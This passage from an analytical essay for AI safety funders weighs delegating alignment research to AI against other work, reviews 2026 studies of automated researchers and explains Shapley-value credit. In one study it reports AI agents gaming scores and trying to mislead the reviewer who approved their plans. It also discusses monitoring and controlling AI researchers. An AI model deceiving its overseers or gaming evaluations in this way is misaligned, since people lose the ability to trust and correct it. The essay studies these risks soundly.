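The formula assumes that the work is equally valuable whether or not delegation succeeds, which is often false. In an earlier version of the example, A had an even chance of success, and B added 0.2 points if A succeeded and 1.8 if it failed, for an average of 1 point. Suppose delegation to AI systems works exactly when A succeeds. It then works half the time, so the formula implies that B keeps 1 − 0.5 × 0.9, or 55%, of its value.

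That is far too low. When delegation works, B is worth only 0.2 points, so delegation recovers 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.09 points on average. B keeps 0.91 of its 1 point. The general calculation is:

value kept = *v* − *P* × *f* × (value of the work in the cases where delegation works)

So the option of delegating to later AI systems barely reduces the value of doing work now that matters mainly if alignment fails, such as research on how training makes AI systems hostile. It reduces the value of writing Clifton's bargaining manual for aligned systems much more.

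### Applying the discount consistently

People often use the delegation argument against research on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. They say that if alignment succeeds, aligned AI can do that research, and if it fails, there is little hope of shaping the future anyway. In *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, DiGiovanni objects that the same reasoning applies to alignment research.

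He points out that OpenAI's alignment team mainly plans to delegate alignment work to AI, and that Anthropic partly plans to do so. The work they hope to delegate arguably includes the hardest part, aligning AI on tasks whose results people can't evaluate.

DiGiovanni describes two beliefs that seem fairly common among alignment researchers. One is that aligning models on tasks people can evaluate isn't very hard, and that companies would do it anyway to make their models useful. The other is that purely predictive models, which pursue no goals, could help with the harder tasks at very little risk of a takeover. If both are true, AI will make a lot of present alignment work obsolete too.

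Alignment researchers do have reasons for working on alignment now, but several of these apply equally to s-risks:

- People who have practised the research themselves can recognise good work when an AI produces it, and can supply examples to train the AI on.
- Early research shows how hard a problem is, which helps people decide whether to oppose deploying certain systems at all.
- If each generation of AI helps to align the next, mistakes in the human input at the start can carry through the whole series. How prone AI systems are to conflict may depend on such early choices as well, including how they reason about decisions and what they initially believe.

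The usual reply is that the two discounts can differ in size. DiGiovanni largely accepts this. He would probably agree that alignment work is more likely to change the chance of misalignment than s-risk work is to change the chance of an s-risk, but he thinks people overstate the gap. One commenter replied that they already discount alignment research for this reason.

There is a good reason for the discounts to differ. People can delegate research safely only to systems they can trust, so they can't delegate the alignment work that makes the first such systems trustworthy. Suppose that this accounts for half of A, and that the other half of A and all of B keep 37% of their value:

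| How the funder applies the discount | A alone | B alone | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| To neither | 8 points | 5 points | 1.6 |
| To B only | 8 points | 1.85 points | 4.3 |
| To all of both | 2.96 points | 1.85 points | 1.6 |
| To B and half of A | 5.48 points | 1.85 points | 3.0 |

Discounting only B exaggerates A's advantage, but discounting both equally ignores a real difference between them. The figure of one half is invented, and it strongly affects the comparison. A funder who thinks companies will make the first research systems trustworthy for commercial reasons should use a smaller figure.

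### The same dispute about other causes

People who work on global health or farm animals have had a similar dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some contributors argue that if transformative AI is only a few years away, it will either solve the problems in these fields or destroy everyone, so only work on AI is worth doing now. Others have answered, much as DiGiovanni does, that if AI will solve other problems, it may solve AI safety too, so each project needs its own assessment.

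AI is more likely to solve a problem by itself if the only obstacle is a missing invention and nobody gains from leaving the problem unsolved. Factory farming, for example, meets neither condition. AI might invent a cheap way to grow meat without animals, but people would still have to build the factories, change the law and persuade shoppers to eat it. Meat companies could also use AI to make factory farming more profitable. Work with quick results keeps some value even if timelines are short, since five years of better conditions for animals are worth having even if AI ends factory farming in the sixth.

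One critic answered that this misses the main objection to other causes, which is that work on them may keep all its value and still do less good than work on AI. That is correct, and it applies within AI safety too. A funder who learns that B cannot be delegated knows only that B is still worth 5 points, and must still compare it with everything else the money could buy.

### Repairing faults that people can measure

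How much to discount present research depends on what AI systems can do, which several groups tested in 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents tried to repair ten faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth) and answering harmful requests that users had disguised.

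For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. Agents could see what the others had tried. The rules banned them from copying answers from stronger models or using the benchmarks' data, and the researchers kept another benchmark secret as a final check.

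The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. The mean is zero if a method fails to improve even one benchmark, so the agents had to find methods that worked on all of them.

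The agents succeeded for all ten faults. In every case the leading method also improved the model on the secret benchmark, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, their methods did not carry over to new tests.

Chen and his co-authors also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. These ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

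This comparison is unfair to the human researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. In a more informative comparison, the team started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. For this kind of task, a researcher's suggestion about where to start seems to add little. But agents in both groups had read the same human literature, so human research may still have helped them.

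Perhaps the most relevant experiment for delegation used a slightly weaker model to align a stronger one. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet had been optimising for that audit, which covers only ten faults.

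Anthropic's announcement of these results, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), has a broader title than the paper, which reports success only for "well-characterized" failures. The paper's title is the better guide, because there is no benchmark for a fault that nobody has noticed, and a fault that appears only after days of work can't be studied in 30-minute experiments.

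The study also provides some evidence about whether the agents can be trusted. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. None of the cheating produced a winning method. The true rate may be higher, because the agents and the model that confirmed the cheating were both Claude Opus 4.8 and may share blind spots.

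### Research without a score to improve

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing credit and full web access to write its own paper on each question. Those researchers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

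The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and spent less than half of the $3,000.

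The agents also had plenty of warning. They asked AI reviewers for feedback dozens of times, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the problems the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

Two papers are a very small sample. The authors also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's software, and saw nearly all the same failures. OpenAI has since released more capable models, so these results may understate what agents can do.

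Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in models can't explain why agents succeeded in one and failed in the other. The software and grading method also differed, but the most likely explanation is the task. Chen's agents always had feedback on whether their last attempt had improved the score. Kirgis's agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question and when to start again, and they did both badly.

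### OpenAI's research intern

In September, OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still chose the research priorities and decided whether to deploy a system.

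OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). As TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose sharply between March and October:

| Time the task would take a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
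| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely with the type of work. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models.

OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. This effect could be large. For example, if agents always succeed at 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, increasing the share of easy tasks from 20% to 60% would raise the success rate from 22% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. If researchers are instead giving agents harder work than before, the figures would understate the improvement. The figures also come from OpenAI's measurements of its own systems.

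OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. Those who did the same work on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, and one credited the assistant with key insights. But researchers working on later training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

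This is weak evidence, because people may remember their own contributions best, but it fits the other results. In 2026 AI systems did much of the well-specified work in AI research, while people supplied most of the ideas and judgement, especially in safety. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long, and a funder planning several years ahead shouldn't assume they will.

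The figures also bear on whether anyone will direct AI systems to safety work. Chen's agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. But OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, so companies have plenty of other work for them. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, its teams quickly moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall in computing for Astra.

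If AI labour stays scarce, doing B now frees later systems for other work. If that work would be worth 1 point, funding B now is worth 5 − 0.7 × (4.5 − 1), or 2.55 points, slightly more than C.

### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research delegated to AI could go badly wrong even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next is safe to deploy.

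That judgement depends on tasks that have no clear standard and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a test result implies about a system's behaviour outside the test, or combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same mistake. Human researchers make errors on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as choosing a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested.

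In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment, people might discover them only after deploying a dangerous system they believed was safe.

Kirgis's study shows how much knowledge it can take to spot bad research. The original authors could grade the agents' papers confidently because they had spent months on the same questions. Someone who delegates a question to avoid studying it won't have that knowledge, which supports DiGiovanni's point about practice.

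A misleading result can be worse than none, so the calculation should include the chance of one. Suppose there is a 70% chance that delegation works, a 20% chance that it produces nothing, and a 10% chance that it produces a convincing but false result that raises catastrophe risk by 10 points. Leaving B to later systems then recovers 0.7 × 4.5 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.15 points on average. If doing B now would avoid the false result, it is worth 5 − 2.15 = 2.85 points, which is again more than C.

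Bowkis and colleagues rely mainly on argument and give no probability for this kind of failure. Human researchers working alone could also wrongly conclude that a system is safe. So a funder should count only the extra danger that delegation creates, which could be small if people check the results well.

### Dividing a programme before discounting it

Applying a single discount to a whole programme can lead to a bad decision, because AI is much better at some kinds of research than others. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates experiments, conceptual research on what alignment means and how to measure it, and the practical work of making a particular system more aligned. He expects experiments to be among the easiest to automate, because they need much the same skills as research on making AI more capable. Conceptual research is harder to automate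 because there is no reliable signal of progress.

Suppose half of B's $10M would pay for repairing measured faults and half for conceptual research, and that each half is worth 2.5 points before any discount. The probabilities below are invented:

| Half of B | *P* | *f* | Share kept | Value now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing measured faults | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19% | 0.475 points |
| Conceptual research | 0.5 | 0.6 | 70% | 1.75 points |

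All of B is now worth 2.225 points, less than the 2.5 points C would yield. But a funder who pays for only the conceptual half of B and spends the other $5M on C gets 1.75 + 1.25 = 3 points.

Delegation can make some present work more valuable. If AI systems will soon run thousands of experiments to improve whatever people measure, choosing what to measure matters more, so Cotton-Barratt gives this work higher priority. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks and agents search for methods. A bad benchmark could also do more harm. Cotton-Barratt warns that optimising for the best available measure might produce a less aligned system than following the developers' best guess about training.

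### Checklist: work that is hard to delegate

A piece of work should get a small discount, or none, if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- **Does safe delegation depend on it?** People have to align the first AI researchers, and find ways to check their work, before relying on them. This includes building tests whose correct answers don't come from another AI, and training enough people to recognise a bad result. Once trustworthy systems exist, they can take over much of the later work of the same kind.
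- **Must it come before a choice that people can't reverse?** Examples include releasing a model that anyone can copy, deploying a system that might escape human control, and letting AI systems lock in how their successors will bargain. The funder should compare the likely date of the choice with the date by which AI could finish the research and people could check it. If the choice comes first, a rough answer now is worth more than an excellent one afterwards.
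- **Does it depend on people agreeing?** DiGiovanni's example is reducing the race between AI companies. AI could draft a treaty and design ways to verify it, so people can delegate those parts. But governments and companies would still have to accept the terms and believe that their rivals will keep to them, and an AI that one side built may not be able to persuade the other.

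## Dividing credit when several actors contribute

Treaties and other work that depends on agreement usually have several contributors, as do overlapping strategies with different funders. Each contributor may want to know how much of the result to claim. If each claims its own counterfactual impact, the claims often don't add up to what the contributors achieved together.

Suppose that one foundation has paid for A and another for B, and that together they have cut catastrophe risk by 9 points. Without A the cut would have been 5 points, so the first foundation claims 4. Without B it would have been 8, so the second claims 1. The claims add up to 5, because neither foundation claims the 4 points of overlap. If each foundation instead claims what its strategy would have achieved alone, both count the overlap:

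| How each foundation counts | Claim for A | Claim for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if its strategy came last | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| As if its strategy came first | 8 | 5 | 13 |

The true total is 9. With complements, the errors run in the opposite direction. In the earlier example, where success needed two achievements, two contributors who each count themselves as last claim 24 points each, or 48 in all, although the true total is 39.

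### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, credits each contributor with its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the contributors could have joined. Two strategies can join in two orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 8 | 1 |
| B, then A | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 6 | 3 |

The credits of 6 and 3 add up to 9. With two contributors, the rule gives each what it would achieve alone minus half the overlap, so A gets 8 − 2 and B gets 5 − 2.

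For any number of contributors *n*, the credit of contributor *i* is a sum over every coalition *S* (every group of contributors, including the empty one) that leaves *i* out:

credit of *i* = sum of [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ v(*S* and *i*) − v(*S*) ]

|*S*| is the number of contributors in the coalition, and *n*! is the number of possible orders. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*. For A in the example, *S* is either empty or contains only B, each in half of the orders, so A's credit is ½ × 8 + ½ × 4.

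Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that people who want to do good should maximise this figure instead of their counterfactual impact. He points out that it is the only rule with all of these properties:

- The credits add up to the total.
- Interchangeable contributors get equal credit.
- The credits for two separate pieces of work add up to the credit for both together.
- Someone who would add nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

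The last property doesn't follow from the other three, although Sempere suggests it might. Dividing the total equally among everyone, including bystanders who did nothing, satisfies the first three but not the last.

In one of his examples, twenty people can each do a separate project worth 10, or they can all join one worth 100 that fails if anybody drops out. If each expects the rest to join, joining has a counterfactual impact of 100 and working alone has an impact of 10, so they all join and achieve 100 instead of the 200 they could have achieved separately. The Shapley value of joining is only 100 ÷ 20, or 5, so people who maximise Shapley value choose the separate projects.

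The Shapley value also divides credit for duplicated work. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so the world would have had it even if one of them hadn't. Each man's counterfactual impact is therefore zero, but the Shapley value gives him half the credit.

### Different questions need different measures

Defenders of counterfactual impact reply that each figure is correct but that the figures should not be added. The first foundation's 4 points are what would be lost if only A disappeared, and the second's 1 point is what would be lost if only B disappeared. Losing both would cause a loss of 9 points, measured against a world that has neither. Similarly, someone who pulls a child out of a pond, calls an ambulance and gives first aid may have done three things that were each necessary, but has saved only one child.

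This reply is right, and Shapley values can mislead someone who is deciding what to do. Suppose the large foundation has already paid for A, and the small one must spend $10M on either B or C. B has a Shapley value of 3 points and C has 2.5, so a foundation that maximises its Shapley value chooses B. But with A already funded, B adds only 1 point, which brings the total to 9. Choosing C would have brought it to 10.5. This disproves Sempere's general claim that the group gets the best total for its money if everyone maximises Shapley value per dollar.

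Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, made the same objection to the simpler idea that each person is responsible for an equal share of what a group achieves. He imagines that rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and that four people can save them all by standing on a platform that works a lift. Four people besides you are ready to do it. If you join them, your share is a fifth of the hundred, or 20 lives, but you could save 10 other people by going elsewhere. On the equal-share view you should join, so those 10 people die even though the miners would have been saved without you.

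In a second case, there are only three other rescuers, so the miners die without you, and you could instead save 50 people elsewhere. Your share of the credit for saving the miners would be 25 lives, so the equal-share view implies that you should go elsewhere, and 50 fewer people are saved overall. The Shapley value also gives you 20 lives in the first case and 25 in the second, because the rescuers are interchangeable, so it leads to the same bad choices.

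A defender of the Shapley value can avoid this by treating decisions that others have already made as fixed. The small foundation is then the only contributor left in the calculation, and its Shapley value is simply its counterfactual impact. So the choice of measure depends on the question:

| Question | What to calculate | Answer in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| What should I do now? | The difference my action makes, given what others have done and how they will respond | If A is in place, spend the next $10M on C |
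| How should we reward past work? | The Shapley value, or another rule the contributors accept | 6 points of credit for A and 3 for B |
| What should we do as a group? | The total for each combination of actions | A with $10M on C, for 10.5 points |

Even for rewards, the Shapley value is only one option. It would split a prize for inventing calculus equally between Newton and Leibniz, which could encourage people to duplicate work that is nearly finished. Paying only for counterfactual impact would give both men nothing, since each invented calculus without needing the other, and people might then avoid any problem that a rival could also solve.

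### Alice, Bob and the two buttons

Maximising counterfactual impact can also lead to a bad result if people misjudge how others will respond. *Counterfactual credit assignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two people, Alice and Bob, who may each press one button. Each press of the green button saves 2 chickens from life on a factory farm. The red button saves 3, but only if both press it.

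| | Bob presses red | Bob presses green |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice presses red** | 3 | 2 |
| **Alice presses green** | 2 | 4 |

Alice goes first and is 99% sure that Bob will press red. She reasons that she can save 3 chickens with red or 2 with green, so she presses red. Bob sees this, faces the same choice between 3 and 2, and presses red too. Each can claim a counterfactual impact of 3, but together they saved 3 chickens when they could have saved 4.

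Bob's choice was correct, because Alice had already pressed red and green would have saved only 2. Alice's choice was correct only if Bob was going to press red whatever she did. If *p* is the probability of that, red gives an average total of 2 + *p* and green gives 4 − 2*p*, so red is better only if *p* is more than two thirds. But Bob could see which button she pressed. If she had pressed green, he would have pressed green too, since a single red press achieves nothing.

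The post adds that counterfactual reasoning gives the right answer once persuasion is one of the options. If Alice is about to press red, Bob does more good by persuading her to press green than by going along with her, because they save 4 chickens instead of 3.

### Two funders who each feel redundant

Safety funders can make similar mistakes. Suppose the large foundation must spend $20M on either A or C, and the small one must spend $10M on either B or C. The totals are:

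| | Small foundation funds B | Small foundation funds C |
|---|---|---|
| **Large foundation funds A** | 9 | 10.5 |
| **Large foundation funds C** | 10 | 7.5 |

If each foundation expects the other to fund its own strategy, both choose C, because C would add more than A when B is in place (5 points versus 4) and more than B when A is in place (2.5 versus 1). Together they then get 7.5 points, the worst result in the table. If each instead expects the other to choose C, they fund A and B and get 9.

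Both foundations calculate their own impact correctly in each case but wrongly predict what the other will do. An announcement would solve this. If the large foundation commits to A first, the small one will choose C, and they will get the best result. If the small foundation commits to B first, the large one will choose C, and the result will be half a point lower. So funders whose programmes overlap should share their plans before they commit money, and ideally the one with the better strategy should commit first.

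### Manheim's charge against narrow counterfactuals

In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, David Manheim (2023) argues that effective altruists (EAs), who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, often cooperate well with one another but badly with outsiders who share their goals. Some like outsiders to fund a project because this puts more "non-EA money" to use and frees their own for something else. He also criticises the charity evaluator GiveWell for asking whether its donations would lead other malaria funders to give less, which he says treats those funders as opponents.

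His main example is the three Western COVID-19 vaccines of 2020. Since any two would have existed without the third, each seems to have had little counterfactual value. He then imagines making the decision in advance, when three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that a given team is the only one to succeed is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If each team values its work at 12.5% of the value of a vaccine, the three figures add up to 37.5%, even though the chance of getting at least one vaccine is 87.5%.

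A commenter replied that 12.5 percentage points is the right figure for a team that knows the other two will go ahead. If the others might drop out, the team's work is worth more, because it adds 25 percentage points to the chance of a vaccine if there is one other team and 50 if there is none. The Shapley value is the average of the three figures, about 29 percentage points.

Manheim fears that teams using the 12.5% figure would all give up even when a vaccine is worth three times what a team costs. He is right, but the Shapley value has the same result in that case, and a different bad result when a vaccine is worth slightly more:

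| Value of a vaccine | Best plan | If every team uses 12.5% | If every team uses 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a team's cost | One team | No team goes ahead | No team goes ahead |
| 4 times a team's cost | One or two teams | No team goes ahead | All three go ahead |

The commenter suggests that the teams talk to one another, since they have the same goal. They can calculate the best number of teams and then decide which ones go ahead.

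Manheim answers that funders often can't settle everything in advance and that they make new decisions every year, so a funder who seems to be moving last is still influencing what others do next. He agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that Shapley values are for cases where other people's decisions are still "live". After further criticism in the comments on *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism*, he accepted that Shapley values are "the wrong tool", but he still thinks narrow counterfactual reasoning discourages cooperation. He says that telling funders to model counterfactuals better doesn't help, because it amounts to telling them to get the right answer.

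His criticism is fair when a funder treats everyone else's plans as fixed. A complete estimate of counterfactual impact would include how other funders react over several years, not only in the current round. GiveWell's question about malaria funders is therefore reasonable, as long as the answer accounts for what those funders do with the money they save.

### When no single act makes a difference

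Sometimes an outcome is overdetermined, which means that no individual could have changed it by acting differently. In one of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. By the counterfactual measure, neither gunman harmed him, because he would have died anyway. In another of Parfit's cases, five people save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform, but four would have been enough, so none of the five was individually necessary.

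Parfit concluded in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no harm by itself. Similarly, an act can be what someone ought to do because it is one of a set that together help people.

He later changed his mind. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, says "the mistake was mine" and argues that we never need to appeal to sets of acts. To decide what to do, it is enough to ask what each act can be expected to achieve, given what others may do. He compares outcomes to a landscape in which better outcomes are higher, and distinguishes two ways a group can get stuck:

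- **Flat valley:** nobody can improve the outcome alone, but trying does no harm. Any chance that enough others will also try is a good reason to do so.
- **Lower peak:** a better outcome exists, but anyone who moves towards it alone makes things worse. People need good reason to think that others will move too.

Alice and Bob are on a lower peak when both have chosen red, because the total would fall from 3 to 2 if only one of them switched. The two foundations are on a lower peak if the large one funds C and the small one funds B. Parfit notes that even a small downside to trying turns a flat valley into a lower peak.

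Philosophers still disagree about redundant participation. Eggleston (2009), in *Does Participation Matter?*, argues that Parfit's 1984 discussion is inconsistent. But funders and companies don't need to settle the question of blame to ask how they could together improve a situation that none of them can improve alone.

Suppose five AI companies could each release a model that would raise catastrophe risk by 10 points, and releases after the first would add nothing. Each company expects the others to go ahead, so it judges its own release harmless. All five may be right, yet together they add 10 points of risk. Sempere gives a similar example in which ten people each publish a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each copy makes no difference given the other nine, so he uses the Shapley value to assign each person a tenth of the damage.

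Dividing the blame doesn't show a company how to prevent the damage. If it holds back alone, it loses business and the risk stays the same. But the companies could draft an agreement that takes effect only if all five sign, which makes each signature decisive if the other four sign. Suppose the agreement would lower the risk by 10 points, and each of the other four has an independent 80% chance of signing. A company that signs then lowers the risk by 0.8⁴ × 10, or about 4.1 points on average. With ten companies and the same assumptions, the figure falls to about 1.3 points. Parfit also thought that such unanimous agreements are hard to reach in large groups.

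Companies have to word conditional promises carefully. If every company promised only what Anthropic has, to match its competitors once they have all contained the risk, each could wait forever for the others to act first. Under a joint agreement, they would all act at the same time.

Funders can use the same method when a programme needs a minimum amount of money. If a $10M programme achieves nothing until it is fully funded, ten foundations can each pledge $1M on condition that the other nine do too. This way, no foundation risks spending $1M on a programme that never gets the rest of its funding.

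A contribution can also be very small without being redundant. Parfit imagines a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart, which carries it to a thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives every man only a thousandth of a pint more, perhaps too little to notice, but together the pints give each man a full pint. Similarly, if a hundred model releases each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 9.5%. For a company, dismissing its own 0.1% risk as too small to matter is a different mistake from wrongly assuming that its rivals would cause the same harm anyway.

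### Limits of the Shapley value

The Shapley value depends on who counts as a separate contributor. Suppose A consists of two teams that achieve nothing without each other. If they count separately, B is one of three contributors. It adds 5 points if it joins first or second and 1 point if it joins last, so its credit is (5 + 5 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 3.7. The two A teams get about 2.7 each. A's total credit falls from 6 to 5.3, although nobody has done anything differently.

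Sempere found a much larger effect in an invented example about vaccination in India. A charity sends reminders that lead 500,000 more people to use vaccines the government already provides. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for half of them, at a cost of $0.40 each. If the government consists of ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity gets credit for one eleventh of them, at $2.20 each.

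An actor's share of the credit also depends on how many others could have done the same work. In another of Sempere's examples, an organisation has a job worth 100 units to the world, and any qualified applicant could do it. With one applicant, the organisation and the applicant get 50 each. With three, the organisation gets 75 and each applicant 8.3, including the two who are not hired. With seven, it gets 87.5 and each applicant 1.8. (Sempere gives 85.7 and 2.4 for seven applicants, but those are the figures for six.) Anyone using these shares to reward the person who did the job would therefore have to decide how many people could have done it, and whether to count those who never applied.

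Calculating Shapley values also requires an estimate of what each possible coalition would achieve. With two contributors that means three estimates, and with ten it means 1,023. Sampling some of the orders in which contributors could join gives an approximate result, as Sempere notes, but someone still has to estimate what each sampled coalition would have achieved. Most of those coalitions have never existed, so there may be little evidence about them. A funder deciding whether to support one more programme needs only two estimates, one with the programme and one without it.

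## What a marginal comparison says about superintelligent systems

The word "strategy-swallowing" comes from a 2013 LessWrong thread, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was then trying to build a "Friendly AI", an advanced system that would reliably do good, before anyone built a dangerous one. A commenter, Furcas, thought humanity would almost certainly fail at this. But if things did turn out well, Furcas put the chance that MIRI's work had been valuable at more than 10%, and perhaps 50%.

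Carl Shulman, a research fellow at MIRI, thought a catastrophe was less likely than Furcas did, and that MIRI was less likely to be what prevented it. He argued, among other things, that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety and build such a system in under 50 years, then 100 to 500 AI systems that were "not very superhuman" but ran 1,200 times as fast should be able to do it in less than a month.

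At that speed, 100 systems do 10,000 worker-years of labour in a month (100 × 1,200 ÷ 12), which is 20 times the 500 worker-years that ten people do in 50 years. Even if each step had to wait for the one before, so that extra workers didn't help, 50 years of work would take about 15 days (50 years ÷ 1,200).

Shulman also gave reasons to think that people could control such systems. Societies restrain human criminals, and the designers of an AI have further advantages because they can alter its desires, test copies of it and read its internal states. The systems could also help improve the controls, so that people could move to more capable systems step by step.

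In this argument, strategy A is to have closely controlled AI systems do the research, and strategy B is for a small human team to do it first. B makes the difference only if it succeeds and A fails:

chance that B makes the difference = P(B succeeds and A fails)

If A would succeed whenever B would, this is zero, and A has swallowed B completely.

### Wei Dai's objections

Another commenter, Wei Dai, raised several objections, which amount to cases in which B succeeds and A fails.

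An AI system might be very good at achieving goals and still be unable to solve the philosophical problems that Wei Dai thought a Friendly AI required, such as those about consciousness and decision theory. Shulman replied that the system would only need to predict what human philosophers would conclude. Wei Dai thought that any system capable of this would probably be strongly superintelligent in other fields, and therefore dangerous. Shulman then suggested much smaller tasks. A system might look for a proof that a computer can check, or predict how useful a researcher would find each of ten papers. The researcher would then read one of the papers at random and score the prediction.

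Wei Dai also worried that people would be able to check very little of the work if it had to be finished within a month. Suppose the systems have to wait while people do some share of the 50 years' work at ordinary speed, and that using more systems doesn't shorten the sequence:

| Share of the work that people do | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | 15 days |
| 0.1% | 33 days |
| 1% | 6.5 months |
| 10% | 5 years |

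So people could do less than a tenth of one percent of the work if it had to be finished in a month. Shulman suggested that the systems could check one another, with people monitoring them at random. That would save human time, but it would work badly if the systems made the same mistakes, as AI judges often do.

Shulman considered competition the biggest challenge to the plan. The systems might be better at making AI more capable than at making it safe, in which case the plan would help only if everyone could hold off building stronger systems until the safety work was done. Wei Dai pointed out that if people could cooperate that well, they might do better to agree on a slower and safer approach. He thought the plan might be useful mainly where one group had a large lead and no time for anything safer. Shulman replied that the leader in a technological arms race has usually been more than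 a month ahead.

Wei Dai accepted Shulman's point as an answer to people who believed that either MIRI's plan would succeed or the world would end. But he warned that the claim "if humans can do it, then not very superintelligent AIs can" was easy to misread outside that argument, and suggested that Shulman rephrase it.

### What "if humans can do it" implies

The inference is sound as a claim about ability. If people can do a task, AI systems at least as good as people at every skill it requires can do it too. The word "every" matters because an AI can be far ahead of people at some skills and behind at others. For example, the agents tested in 2026 were good at repairing measured faults but bad at open-ended research.

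It doesn't follow that the first powerful systems will be only somewhat more capable than people. Zvi Mowshowitz made this complaint in *Chevron deference is no more. How will this impact AI regulation?*, about a later interview in which Shulman described the economy after AGI. Mowshowitz agreed with most of Shulman's answers to economists but called the picture "a vision of AGI without ASI" (artificial superintelligence). He argued that if AI systems were doing all the work and transforming the world every few months, they would soon be far more capable than the ones Shulman described, and people would be unlikely to stay in charge.

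A reader replied that Shulman was assuming certain capabilities and working out what people could do with at least those, not predicting that AI would stop at that level. More capable AI would leave the same options open, so his reasoning is a forecast of what will be possible, not of what will happen.

That defence of Shulman's method is fair but limited. People can still run an older, weaker model after someone has built a stronger one, so the option survives improvements in AI unless the stronger system takes control or rivals move so fast that nobody has a month to spare. Mowshowitz was asking what will happen, and a list of options isn't enough to predict that.

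The systems' ability also does not imply that they will be safe to use. A system skilled enough to find the flaws in a safety method is also skilled enough to exploit them. Shulman treated control as a separate claim with its own arguments, which people omit when they quote only the sentence about ability.

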